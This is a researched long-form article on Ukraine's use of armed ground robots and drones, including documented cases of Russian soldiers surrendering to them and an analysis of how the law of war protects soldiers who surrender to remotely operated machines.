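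Russian drones destroy most of the robots that Ukraine loses, according to Rivero. The commander of a robot unit in the Khartiia corps of Ukraine's National Guard said the main threat was FPV drones, especially those controlled through optical fibre. Poritskyi says a supply robot makes seven or eight trips before a drone or shell hits it. A robot that has been hit can often be recovered and repaired, and he says it may then manage another five to seven trips. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in 60 missions, one of them through operator error. His figure isn't directly comparable with Poritskyi's because it counts robots lost, not robots hit.

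An armed robot travels less, but it gives away its position when it fires. Crews therefore have to dig it in, or Russian forces will soon destroy it.

### The 45-day defence

In autumn 2025 Zinkevych's company used a TW-12.7 to defend a crossroads that Russian troops repeatedly tried to get past. Nearly everything known about this comes from him, his corps and DevDroid.

Sources also disagree about when the 45-day operation took place. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) puts it in the summer, Kyiv Post in late October and early November, and Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians* in December. December must be wrong, because UNITED24 Media cites reports published on 15 November. The corps released a video of the robot in December, which probably explains the mistake. Zinkevych's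 company was created only in September, so the operation most likely took place between then and mid-November.

A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps told Washington Technology that drones watched the area continuously. When the drones found Russian soldiers, the operator, about ten kilometres away, received a signal and fired. The robot seems to have worked from an old infantry position converted for it. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, the robot drove forward each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening.

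Every second day the robot went back to a crew sheltering about four kilometres from the line of contact. They cleaned the gun, loaded more ammunition and charged the batteries, which took four hours. The company later bought spare battery packs with its own money and cut this to two hours.

So the robot worked in shifts over the 45 days rather than staying at the crossroads continuously. Servicing alone would have kept it away for 45 to 90 hours in total, and journeys and nights under cover added to that. Zinkevych also told Business Insider that it served at more than one position. Soldiers would otherwise have had to do those shifts, and he estimated that the robot replaced three to six of them.

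*Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, Nasha Niva's summary of a report in *The Telegraph*, says that the Russians never hit the robot and never realised they were fighting a machine. A small vehicle in a prepared position could plausibly have avoided being hit, but the evidence that the Russians never realised what it was is little more than a lack of intercepted radio messages about it. UNITED24 Media mentions several failed attempts to destroy the robot, though the Russian soldiers may have thought they were shooting at an ordinary machine-gun post.

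The corps says the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough, but gives no number of attacks or Russian casualties. DevDroid says the TW-12.7 carries 300 rounds, fewer than the defence ministry's figures for the family, and a Browning would fire them all in under a minute. Even 1,000 rounds would last only about two minutes. With so little ammunition, the robot could not have fought off large attacks for two days between visits to the crew. It is much more likely to have fired short bursts at two or three men at a time, since Russian infantry usually advanced in groups that small.

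### The assault of March 2026

The best-documented battle involving a TW-7.62 was small. In a statement on 9 March 2026, which Khomenko summarises, DevDroid said that a unit called Disney Squad had used the robot to help repel a Russian assault. The robot first destroyed two Russian drones lying in wait beside a road, then fired on two soldiers, killing one and wounding the other. Russian artillery shelled the area, apparently to destroy the robot, but it kept working and fired on a second group, which withdrew.

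Poritskyi had described a similar fight to NV in January, in which Ukraine's security service used a TW-12.7. The robot shot two waiting drones and later caught three Russian soldiers on a road. It killed one and pinned another down for half an hour, until an FPV drone killed him. Both accounts show a robot working as part of a team against very few men, and both come from the manufacturer, which has no reason to publicise fights its robots lose.

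Crews have also attacked with the heavier TW-12.7. According to LB.ua's *Ukrainian military shows how they destroyed a Russian position using a UGV*, operators of the 44th Mechanised Brigade drove one up to a building with Russian soldiers inside and opened fire. DevDroid said that about 20 were killed, but didn't say whether any of them tried to surrender.

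## How soldiers and a remote operator agree on a surrender

Some of the Russians in the building that the 44th Brigade's robot attacked may have wanted to surrender. They would have had to make this clear to an operator who saw them only through a camera, and he would have needed a way to answer. Infantry do this by shouting, but a ground robot's operator can answer by voice only if his side has a loudspeaker nearby.

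Four messages have to get through. The operator's side demands or offers a surrender, the soldier signals that he accepts, and the operator shows that he has understood and tells the soldier what to do next. If a soldier gives up unasked, the first message is unnecessary, but he still needs the operator's answer. Until it comes, he is standing in the open without a weapon and doesn't know whether anyone has seen him.

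### The "I Want to Live" procedure

In November 2022 the Ukrainian army released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and nervously followed a flying drone to men of the 54th Mechanised Brigade. Petro Yatsenko, a spokesman for Ukraine's headquarters for the treatment of prisoners of war, said in an interview carried by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald that nobody had planned this. Much could have gone wrong but didn't, so the army decided that year to develop a procedure for surrendering to drones.

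The headquarters already ran a programme called "I Want to Live", which had started that September and let Russian soldiers arrange their surrender by phone, website or messaging app. In December the General Staff added drones to it and published a video of instructions in Russian. Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, and Schneier (2022), in *How to Surrender to a Drone*, describe the steps:

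1. The soldier contacts the programme, whose staff give him instructions and, if necessary, coordinates.
2. He reaches the place exactly on time, because the drone can't stay in the air for long.
3. When he sees the drone, he makes eye contact with it and raises his hands to the sides and up.
4. The pilot moves the drone up and down a few metres.
5. The drone sets off at walking pace, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.

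The up-and-down movement is the pilot's acknowledgement, as two American military lawyers explain in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023).

If the drone's battery runs low before the walk is over, the pilot flies it home, and the soldier must stay where he is until another arrives. He then has to greet the new drone in the same way, with eye contact and raised arms. This makes sense because the new drone may have a different pilot, who needs to see that the soldier is giving up. But the wait is the weakest part of the procedure, because the soldier is alone between the lines with no weapon or escort, and the next drone overhead may be Russian. Both armies fly the same Chinese Mavics, and the steps don't include a way to tell them apart.

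By mid-December 2022 Ukrainian officials had counted 1.2 million inquiries about the programme, but only about 4,300 direct requests for information on how to surrender. Yatsenko would say only that more than a handful of soldiers had surrendered to drones. Most contacts came in the evening, when soldiers had free time, according to Articles of War's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023), and some callers only wanted to know what to do if they ever needed to surrender. Those callers may matter more than the appointments, because a soldier who has seen the video knows how to behave when a drone finds him, whether or not he has phoned anyone.

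Arranging a surrender in advance removes most of the difficulty, because the pilot knows where to look and whom to expect. As far as anyone has reported, neither the men in the January footage nor the other prisoners described below had done this.

### The demand

Speaking is the quickest way to make an offer. In February 2026 Ukraine's 158th Mechanised Brigade used a drone with a loudspeaker to capture two Russians, call signs Horets ("Highlander") and Khirurh ("Surgeon"), on the North Slobozhanskyi front. The two then recorded an appeal to their comrades, and three more men surrendered, according to *A Ukrainian drone with a loudspeaker captured five occupiers*, a report by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency. A soldier has little reason to believe an enemy's promise, but a comrade who has accepted the offer and is evidently still alive is more credible, although the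 listener can't know whether the captors forced him to speak.

In July the 425th Assault Regiment, known as Skelia, first fired mortars, and then its pilots flew a large quadcopter to the Russian positions near Pokrovsk and ordered the men there to lay down their weapons. Three of them followed instructions from the drone to Ukrainian lines, and the operation took two days, according to Zhorov (2026) in *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю*. The Hart border guards' drone also had a loudspeaker, and the Russians used it as a landmark, walking towards it with their hands up, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian military captured Russians thanks to drone with loudspeaker*.

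A drone carrying a loudspeaker has to come close for anyone to hear it over the rotors, and men in a cellar during shelling may hear nothing. The loudspeaker also works in only one direction, so a soldier who hasn't understood where to go, or who has a wounded friend inside, has no way to tell the operator. Zhorov writes that the quadcopter carried a microphone, but this is surely a slip, since a microphone beside the rotors would pick up little else.

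Printed instructions have the same limitation and are slower. In 2022 Ukrainian units fired rockets that each scattered 1,500 leaflets over Russian positions to reach soldiers without an internet connection. Drones have also dropped written instructions. The crew can't tell whether anyone has read a leaflet until somebody acts on it, and can't correct it if the safe route changes.

Russian crews have tried dropping radios instead. A drone platoon commander said that when Ukrainians came out and laid down their weapons, his men dropped them a radio on the Russians' frequency so that they could talk to their escorts. His account comes from Russia's defence ministry and appeared in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Дроны ВС РФ сбрасывают радиостанции желающим сдаться солдатам ВСУ* (2026). *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), from the state outlet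 RIA Novosti, describes a Russian drone leading a Ukrainian soldier into captivity. Neither report is independent evidence, but the idea is a good one because a radio lets the soldier answer in words, though it may also let his own side listen.

### The soldier's sign and the operator's answer

A soldier can signal surrender by raising his hands, without equipment or a common language. The Ukrainian instructions are to hold the arms out to the sides as well as up, presumably because arms held straight up are hard to see from directly overhead. But a badly wounded soldier may be unable to make the gesture.

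A written sign is harder to misunderstand, but the soldier needs writing materials, and the operator needs daylight and a camera close enough to read it.

For the operator, answering a surrender is harder still, because soldiers already associate a drone's movements with attack. In December 2025, pilots of the 127th Heavy Mechanised Brigade pursued a group of Russians through a wood for about two hours before some of them dropped their weapons and waved at the camera. The drone hovered above them without releasing anything, which was the "decisive signal", according to ArmyInform's *Sick convicts and a deceived kenyan* (2025). The signal was ambiguous because a drone also hovers while its pilot lines up a grenade, so the men could tell that their surrender had been accepted only when a few more seconds passed without an attack. The pilot then used a flashlight to show them which way to walk.

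The operator of a ground robot has even fewer ways to answer a surrendering soldier. He can stop the robot, reverse it or turn its turret, but no known Ukrainian instruction gives these movements a meaning, and a man in front of the gun could easily think a turning turret is about to fire. Holding fire is probably the operator's clearest answer, unless a colleague has a flying drone overhead.

A single crew responds to the soldiers' attempt to surrender. Articles of War asks how that crew would tell other Ukrainian units that the men walking towards them have surrendered. Other pilots may be looking for targets in the same fields without having seen the soldiers raise their hands.

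### The dugout in Kharkiv region

The fullest account of such an exchange concerns two Russians whom the 3rd Assault Brigade captured in Kharkiv region. The brigade announced the capture on 9 July 2025 as the first surrender to ground robots in history, but did not say when it happened (Fratsyvir, 2025, *Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots*). O'Grady and Korolchuk (2025) reconstructed it for The Washington Post from the brigade's footage and interviews with its commanders, and dated it to early June in *Ukraine's Land Drone Use Doubles As Russian Troops Fear Of Them Grows*.

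The Russians were holding fortified positions in a tree line. They had withstood two assaults by neighbouring Ukrainian units, according to *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025), and Russian drones kept them supplied. The brigade planned to blow up their dugout with robots and then send in infantry.

A crew of three, under a commander called Vladyka, loaded three anti-tank mines onto a type of small wheeled robot that cost about $1,500 to build. The robot had no camera, so its operator steered it using video from an unarmed drone overhead. Another unit flew an FPV drone into the barricade in front of the dugout, and the robot then toppled in and exploded. Nobody came out. A second FPV drone hit the entrance, and a second robot stopped a few feet away.

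Then a soldier put his head out and held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender". The pilot lowered the drone towards him to show that he had understood, then tilted it to indicate which way to walk. Two Russians came out without weapons or body armour, each holding one side of the sign. They followed the drone along a lane to Ukrainian troops, who ordered them to the ground. "They understood everything right away," the pilot, call sign Major, told Naber (2025) in *Why Ukraine Remains the World’s Most Innovative War Machine*.

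The threat came from the ground robot, but every signal passed through the flying drone. If the drone had lost its link a minute earlier, nobody on the Ukrainian side would have seen the sign. The operator of a Droid TW-7.62 depends less on a drone because the robot has its own cameras.

The Ukrainians were suspicious too. The commander, Mykola (evidently the Zinkevych who later ran the 45-day defence), filmed his screen in delight but still feared a trap. A sergeant who had been waiting to storm the position said "we thought we were being played". They could wait because the robot was still outside the dugout with its explosives. Afterwards the crew drove it into an empty field and detonated it, because a Russian drone might have hit it as it got back to Ukrainian troops.

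The accounts differ on some details. In Naber's account, the Russians appeared while the crew was still loading the second robot. Zinkevych told Melkozerova (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution*, that the assault infantry were five kilometres from the target, but O'Grady and Korolchuk write that they had only several hundred yards to advance. The figures for explosives also differ, possibly because they describe different loads. The brigade's figure of 21 to 22.5 kilograms of TNT, in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, is for three mines like those on the first robot, while The Washington Post's 138 pounds (63 kilograms) seems to be the load of the second.

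Zinkevych also told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko of CNN that the brigade took the position "without a single shot being fired". This is true only if "shot" excludes the two FPV drones and the robot full of mines. Hubina refers to the "surviving Russians", which suggests that others died in the dugout, though no account gives a number.

*A drone lab on the front lines* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) describes the capture of seventeen men. This is almost certainly the same event as the capture of two men that the brigade announced, because the brigade, the region and the claim to be first all match. The brigade probably wouldn't have announced two prisoners if it had taken seventeen. None of the more detailed accounts mentions a broadcast, so the robot probably had no loudspeaker. No better evidence has surfaced of anyone demanding a surrender through a ground robot.

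### The 131st battalion's machine gun

Signalling was much simpler when the 131st Separate Reconnaissance Battalion used an armed robot to help take prisoners in the winter of 2026, because Ukrainian scouts were within shouting distance.

In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*, the head of the battalion's combat training group, call sign Mengel, described a capture in March. He said Russians on the Huliaipole front heard a machine gun nearby and decided to surrender without thinking about who was firing it. The gun was on a ground robot. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot kept their own weapons on the Russians and led them away. Mengel didn't explain how he knew what the Russians had thought, but the battalion could have asked them.

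*Кричали так, что было слышно далеко* (Hrynyshyna, 2026) relates a longer account that the commander of the battalion's robot platoon, call sign Veter, gave to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal in September. Scouts were searching a settlement that winter without knowing exactly where the Russians were. One group ran into them, and a scout was fatally wounded. The group pulled back, and the Ukrainians attacked with bomber drones, FPV drones and the robot's machine gun for five to seven minutes. Another group of scouts was near enough to communicate with the Russians, who stopped shooting and shouted very loudly that they wanted to surrender. The battalion took four or five prisoners.

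Mengel and Veter were probably describing the same operation. The battalion matches, the timing is compatible, and in both accounts a robot fires a machine gun while soldiers wait close by. But Mengel gave no date or number of prisoners and didn't mention a Ukrainian death, Veter named no place, and Mengel said this wasn't the first capture of its kind. If it was the same fight, Mengel somewhat overstated the robot's role when he said its machine gun "was enough" to persuade the Russians, because bombs and FPV drones were hitting them as well.

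In both versions the Russians surrendered to people, so the scouts could shout back and nobody had to interpret a gesture on a screen. This required scouts to be in the settlement, and one of them died there. The Kharkiv crew took its prisoners without a loss, but only because the Russians happened to have some cardboard and a drone was watching by chance.

### What soldiers weigh

Ukrainians who work with armed robots think the machines frighten Russians into surrendering. Yuriy, a mechanic in a robot company, told the German broadcaster DW that being attacked by a robot from a kilometre and a half away is "psychologically difficult". Veter said that a heavy machine gun firing from a distance takes away any wish to resist. This is plausible, because infantry can hope to kill or scare off a human gunner, but hitting a robot only breaks a machine, and the operator can send another.

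Fear of dying explains both surrenders without any special dread of machines. By Mengel's account, the 131st battalion's prisoners didn't know the gun was on a robot, so an ordinary machine gun would presumably have had the same effect. In Kharkiv region, the men had just survived one explosion and could see more explosives outside. The robot's 21-year-old operator, call sign LaCoste, was surprised at how fast they decided, but said he understood why, because there were enough explosives "to destroy a dugout".

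Many of the prisoners were also in a terrible state before anyone offered them a chance to surrender. Two former convicts captured near Pokrovsk by the National Guard's Spartan brigade said their commanders had ordered them to reach a point and wait for instructions, then abandoned them. Their feet were frostbitten by the time a drone with a loudspeaker offered to let them surrender, according to ArmyInform's *They smoked us out and a drone ordered us to surrender* (2026). The 425th Regiment's prisoners said they had sometimes gone five days without water. Men captured during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2026 described eating bark and grass, and some said they "didn't want to die in vain", according to Kottasová and Vlasova's *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (2026).

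Nearly all of this testimony comes from prisoners whose captors were filming them, so they had strong reason to say what the Ukrainians wanted to hear. Their accounts of hunger, at least, have some support from prominent Russian military bloggers, who complained about supply shortages and failures of command after the autumn surrenders.

A soldier also has to weigh the risk that the Ukrainians will kill him anyway, and the risk that his own side will. The 158th Brigade said that Russian commanders shelled the men who were surrendering to it. These risks may help explain why surrender to drones remained uncommon. *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* (Khomenko, 2026) reports that defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov credited drone units with the surrender of more than 100 Russians in the winter of 2026, which is little more than one a day along the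 whole front.

Voluntary surrender is a crime under Russian law. Articles of War reports that when "I Want to Live" began, Russia blocked its phone numbers and threatened harsh punishment for soldiers who contacted it. A soldier who lies down in front of a machine gun could argue that he had no choice, but that would be harder to argue if he had called a hotline first. Ukrainian units also publish their videos, so a prisoner may later have to explain footage of himself walking out with his hands up.

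Soldiers who surrender may also be sent back to fight after a prisoner exchange. Irina Krynina, of the Russian prisoners' advocacy group Nash Vykhod, told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) that many of the 500 Russians whom Ukraine released in a March 2026 exchange would go to barracks outside Moscow and then back to their units at the front. By her figures, which come from a Ukrainian-run project, 97% of the men were captured in 2024 or 2025, so nearly all had spent between two and 26 months as prisoners. A soldier who knows this may think surrender would only delay his return to combat. In 2022, Ukraine began giving departing prisoners electronic cards that explained how to surrender again, in case they were sent back to fight.

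## When the law protects a soldier who surrenders to a machine

The operators and pilots in these captures held their fire once the Russians had given up, as the law of war required. Nobody may attack a soldier who has clearly surrendered. It is harder to say when a soldier has surrendered if the only enemy in front of him is a machine and its operator is too far away to take him prisoner.

### The rules

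Article 23(c) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has put down his weapons, or can no longer defend himself, and has "surrendered at discretion". Surrendering at discretion means surrendering without conditions.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under Article 40, a commander may not order that there be no survivors. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning a soldier who is in the enemy's power, is disabled by wounds or sickness, or "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article also protects a soldier whom the attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat* in the circumstances, so an operator is not excused if he ignores what is on his screen.

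Customary law contains much the same rules. It consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it binds states that never signed the treaty. Rule 47 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law lists the same three categories as Article 41. Killing or wounding a soldier who has surrendered is also a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

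Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) explains that an attacker doesn't have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, even if the enemy is badly outgunned. So the three Russians in the January footage had to make their intention to surrender clear. If they had given no sign of it, the operator could lawfully have fired on them in the house without warning.

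### Buchan's test

The treaties don't define a clear expression of surrender, and most military manuals don't either. Russell Buchan, a British legal scholar, examined the manuals and the few incidents that had caused legal argument. He proposed three questions:

1. Has the soldier done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the enemy to notice?
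3. Has the soldier submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

This is one scholar's reading of thin evidence, and he calls his conclusions tentative. Even so, *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), a guide from the Geneva security institute DCAF, presents this reading as something every officer and soldier should learn to apply.

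Most manuals accept laying down weapons and raising the hands as a sign of surrender. According to the Red Cross commentary on Article 41, a soldier surprised by the enemy can surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. The meaning of a white flag is less certain. American and Canadian instructions treat it as a request to talk, while the British manual accepts that it has come to mean surrender when a few soldiers show it during a fight. The two Russians in Kharkiv region avoided this problem by writing their intention on cardboard. Retreat doesn't count as surrender because retreating troops can regroup and fight again, so an operator may fire on a soldier who simply runs from a robot.

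A soldier who hides a weapon may not count as having surrendered. Jasutis and colleagues discuss *Korbely v. Hungary*, a 2008 European Court of Human Rights judgment about a shooting during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Tamás Kaszás, who was leading a group of insurgents, had a handgun in his coat. When the officers learned of it, he quarrelled with their commander and then drew the gun, and they shot him. The court held that he had not surrendered, because he had concealed the weapon and never clearly signalled that he was giving up.

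Whether the enemy could have noticed the surrender depends on time, distance and visibility. In 1991 American tanks fitted with ploughs broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. The US Defense Department argued in its report that a soldier has to communicate his surrender when the enemy can receive it and act on it, and that the issue was "one of reasonableness". Buchan accepts this but thinks the attacker also has to make an effort to notice a surrender. For example, a commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to check through binoculars or night-vision goggles before attacking, if this doesn't compromise the mission.

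The operator of a ground robot could zoom in, switch to the thermal camera or ask a drone pilot what he can see. The operator often has more time for this than a rifleman, because nobody is shooting at him, but his picture may be poor and he probably can't hear anything.

After raising his hands, a surrendering soldier must still obey reasonable orders to kneel, lie down or stand still, and Buchan considers a refusal a hostile act that ends the protection. During the Falklands War of 1982, the head of the British army's legal service advised that troops under fire could stay where they were and make surrendering Argentines come to them, provided this didn't put the Argentines at risk from crossfire. That advice is useful to a robot operator, who can't go and fetch anyone. But a soldier can refuse an order only if he has received and understood it, so an operator whose robot has no loudspeaker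 can't conclude much from a failure to obey.

### Can anyone surrender to an aircraft?

The US Law of War Manual also requires that it be feasible for the enemy to accept the surrender. Its examples of surrenders that fail this condition include a soldier who throws down his rifle fifty metres from an enemy position while his own unit is still charging it, and an anti-aircraft crew who fire at one aeroplane and raise their hands seconds before the next one attacks.

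In both examples the enemy has little time or is still fighting. The dispute is about calmer cases, where an aircrew can plainly see that men on the ground want to surrender, but the crew can't land and take them into custody. One view is that such a surrender is never valid, because nobody can reasonably expect an aircraft to take prisoners.

An American Apache helicopter crew acted on that view during the Iraq War. After attacking a truck, the crew radioed that two insurgents had come out of it "wanting to surrender". Their headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that the men "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". The crew opened fire again and eventually killed both men. The incident became public in October 2010, when WikiLeaks published the military's logs. Adam Roberts, a British scholar of the laws of war, called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". He and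 Buchan both think that men on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they make their intention clear and unequivocal.

The advice also did not account for surrenders to aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi soldiers surrendered to American helicopters, including Apaches, as Wallace and Reeves point out in Articles of War. When a US Navy Pioneer reconnaissance drone flew low over Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, to check the damage from a naval bombardment, several Iraqis signalled to it that they wanted to surrender. Coalition troops later landed and took them prisoner, according to Jasutis and colleagues.

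The Faylaka surrender shows that people can surrender to an uncrewed aircraft and survive. It is weaker evidence of what the law requires, because it is unclear from the published accounts whether the Navy thought it had a legal duty to stop shelling or chose to. The Pioneer was also unarmed, and the threat came from a battleship's guns.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, two American military lawyers, wrote in Articles of War in 2023 that most lawyers now judge such cases individually. They favour this approach too. It protects men whom the enemy can realistically capture, and it lets commanders limit the danger to their own troops. The worry behind the strict view is real, because a pilot who spares men he can't capture may meet them again the next day, rearmed.

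Jasutis and colleagues argue that feasibility isn't a condition at all, because Article 41 doesn't mention it. They consider even the manual's word "offer" misleading, because it suggests that the enemy is free to decline. They also quote a Harvard expert manual on air warfare, under which the duty is "to desist from further attack" and not necessarily to detain anyone. A unit that can't escort its prisoners has to release them unharmed, so a lack of guards is a poor reason to shoot soldiers who have surrendered.

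The two approaches differ mainly when the attacker can see the surrender and has time to stop, but nobody can collect the men. Under the case-by-case approach, having no prospect of capture could count against them. Jasutis and colleagues would protect them regardless. Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I and the United States isn't, so in this war the wording of Article 41 carries more weight than the American manual's extra condition.

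Even under that manual, a force can't refuse a surrender because guarding or caring for the prisoners would be inconvenient (Articles of War, *Surrender as a Weapon*, 2026). A Ukrainian commander therefore couldn't order his operator to fire just because sending soldiers to fetch three prisoners would disrupt his plans.

### Control from a distance

The law doesn't say how close a captor has to be. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte consider how much control a drone's operator needs over surrendering soldiers, and compare him to a lone infantryman sent by his unit to meet a group of Russians and escort them back. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered once they followed the infantryman's directions. The operator can do the same job, because he can see the men's raised hands, acknowledge them by moving the drone and lead them to Ukrainian troops.

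The machine doesn't need to be armed either. Twenty soldiers could surrender to an unarmed enemy medic, so there is no good reason why they couldn't surrender to an unarmed drone. The drone may be unable to stop them escaping, but the two lawyers treat that as a separate problem. Whether a weapon is present is only one factor in judging whether the surrender is sincere.

Wallace and Reeves reach much the same conclusion by different reasoning. A soldier who has contacted "I Want to Live" remains a lawful target while he is still with his unit. He becomes *hors de combat* when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it, and he stays protected until Ukrainian troops take him into custody. *Technologically Enabled Surrender Under the Law of Armed Conflict*, a later article by Wallace, Reeves and Hart, a naval officer, also proposes adapting the existing rules to the new technology.

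The two accounts differ, though this doesn't affect whether the pilot may shoot. Wallace and Reeves think the man has not yet been physically captured when he starts to follow the drone. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte think he has already surrendered to Ukrainian forces and fallen into their power. That would make him a prisoner of war at once, so his captors' duties to protect, feed and treat him would begin while he was still walking.

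An armed ground robot resembles a lone infantryman more closely than a small drone does. It has a gun and can wait in a yard for an hour, while a drone's low battery soon forces it to leave. Most of the arguments that no one can surrender to a helicopter are therefore weaker for a robot. A helicopter crew can't land safely beside two men who may be armed, or circle above them until infantry arrive, but a robot is already on the ground and its operator can wait. The robot still can't search anyone or tie their hands, so custody depends on soldiers coming to the robot or prisoners walking to the soldiers.

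The argument about control applies less well to the robot because Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte had in mind a surrender arranged by telephone, with a man waiting at an agreed place and a pilot who knew what sign to give. The January capture apparently had none of this. Still, a soldier's protection under Article 41 depends on his having expressed an intention to surrender, whether or not the operator replies.

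### The January footage, step by step

The law generally allowed the operator to attack the three men while they were in the house, with two possible exceptions. They may have signalled surrender from a window before the video starts, or the man with blood on him may have been too badly hurt to fight. But he walked out, so his wounds had probably not left him defenceless.

The first man came out with his hands up, and the law protected him as soon as the operator could reasonably see them. Published footage seldom helps establish what the operator could see, as Buchan's test requires. Here the robot's own camera filmed the yard, so the operator presumably saw what viewers later saw, though the live picture may have been worse than the recording. None of the descriptions mentions a rifle. If the man had left one in the house, his empty hands would have been enough.

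His surrender didn't cover the other two, because a soldier surrenders only for himself. Men still inside a building may keep fighting. At Goose Green in the Falklands, some Argentines raised a white flag, and enemy fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. The incident is disputed, but the men who fired may not have known about the flag. If someone had shot at the robot from the house near Lyman, the operator could lawfully have fired back at the shooter, but he still couldn't have aimed at the man in the yard. Hitting that man by accident would not automatically have been unlawful, because the law allows some incidental harm in an attack on a lawful target.

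At least one man then took off his body armour. No rule required this, since armour isn't a weapon, but it helped the operator see that he wasn't wearing an explosive vest. The chance that he had a grenade in his pocket wouldn't have justified shooting him while his hands were raised, but if he had reached for the pocket, that might have. Jasutis and colleagues advise soldiers accepting a surrender to keep their guns pointed at the enemy and to fire only at a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, such as a sudden movement towards a concealed weapon. So the operator could lawfully keep the machine gun pointed at the men as they crossed the yard.

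By the time all three were lying in the snow, they had submitted about as completely as anyone can to a machine, whether they were obeying an order or acting on their own initiative. They may also have been in the enemy's power, which gives separate protection under Article 41. Buchan writes that soldiers can be in the enemy's power before anyone seizes them, if they are so much at the enemy's mercy that they no longer pose a military threat. Three men lying in the open in front of a machine gun fit this description well.

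The philosophers Umbrello and Wood extend this idea to autonomous weapons. They argue that as these weapons come to outmatch human soldiers, more and more of the soldiers facing them will be in their power and should count as *hors de combat*. This argument would be hard to apply to the men while they were still in the house, because they had walls around them and perhaps weapons. And if inferior equipment were enough to protect a soldier, the rule that lets an attacker fire on an outgunned enemy without warning would have little effect.

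On the strict view of custody, the law protected the three men only once Ukrainian troops could take hold of them. Taken literally, this would have allowed the operator to shoot them as they lay there. Even a supporter of that view might hesitate to accept this, because Ukrainian soldiers apparently collected the men, which suggests that custody was feasible all along.

The men then had to stay and wait. If a Russian drone had appeared and they had run for the wall, the operator would have had to decide whether they were taking cover or escaping. Jasutis and colleagues discuss a similar case in which forty men surrender and twenty of them start running towards their captors. The twenty may be fleeing fire from their own side, or the surrender may have been a trick. It matters whether they had been ordered to walk slowly, and the captor has to judge separately whether the other twenty still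 mean to surrender.

### If the link had dropped

If the operator had lost the video feed while the men were lying in the snow, the gun would have posed no immediate danger, because the Droid, as far as is known, fires only on his command. The law would still have protected the men, because protection depends on what they do, whether or not anyone is watching.

They might not have noticed the failure. Under the "I Want to Live" procedure, a soldier who loses his drone has to wait for another, but these men had presumably received no such instructions. If they had set off towards Russian lines, they would have been trying to escape, and a Ukrainian crew could have attacked them. Going back indoors because they were freezing would have been more ambiguous. When the picture returned, the operator would have seen an empty yard without knowing whether the men in the house had picked up weapons.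 He would have risked little by waiting, so he should have looked again before firing.

If the men had been walking about with their hands down, another crew that flew over without knowing about the surrender would have had less reason to hold back. If that crew had killed them in good faith, the blame might have fallen on those who knew about the surrender and could have warned other units but didn't.

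### If the weapon had been an FPV drone in its final dive

A diving FPV drone leaves far less time. At 100 km/h, it covers the last 30 metres in about one second. The January robot, with a top speed of about 7 km/h, would have needed 15 seconds. A man who raises his hands when the drone is 30 metres away has surrendered clearly enough, but the pilot may not notice or react before the drone hits him.

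According to the American report on the Gulf War, which dealt with a similar problem, a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that the enemy won't see his surrender, won't recognise it or can't stop an assault already under way. Buchan accepts this reasoning, under which a pilot who had no time to react has not broken the law.

If the pilot has three or four seconds and sees the raised hands, he can no longer use the drone's design as an excuse. He can steer it into a field and lose a cheap drone. A pilot with a fibre-optic drone usually has a clear picture until impact, so he would find it harder to claim he saw nothing. The feasibility dispute matters a great deal here because the drone can't take prisoners and there may be no Ukrainian soldier within several kilometres. On the strict view, the pilot may continue the attack, while Jasutis and colleagues would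 require him to turn the drone away. The wording of Article 41 supports them. A soldier who picks up his rifle again after the drone has gone becomes a lawful target again, so sparing him gives up some military advantage, but not much.

The crew of the explosive robots in Kharkiv region had time to doubt the cardboard sign and wait. An FPV pilot doesn't.

### If the soldier doesn't know he faces a robot

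The Russians who surrendered to the 131st battalion reportedly didn't know that the machine gun firing at them was on a robot. This makes no legal difference, because a soldier surrenders to the enemy's forces rather than to a particular gunner, and Article 41 depends on whether he expresses an intention to surrender.

A soldier's belief about who is watching can affect whether the law protects him, because it can change how he surrenders. A man who thinks infantry are nearby may shout from a cellar and wait for an answer. If there are no scouts within earshot and the robot has no microphone, the operator can't reasonably be expected to know that the man has surrendered, and the law doesn't yet stop the operator from attacking. If the man raised his hands in view of the camera, he would be protected whoever he thought was watching. He would lose that protection if he then realised that there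 was no one behind the gun and ran.

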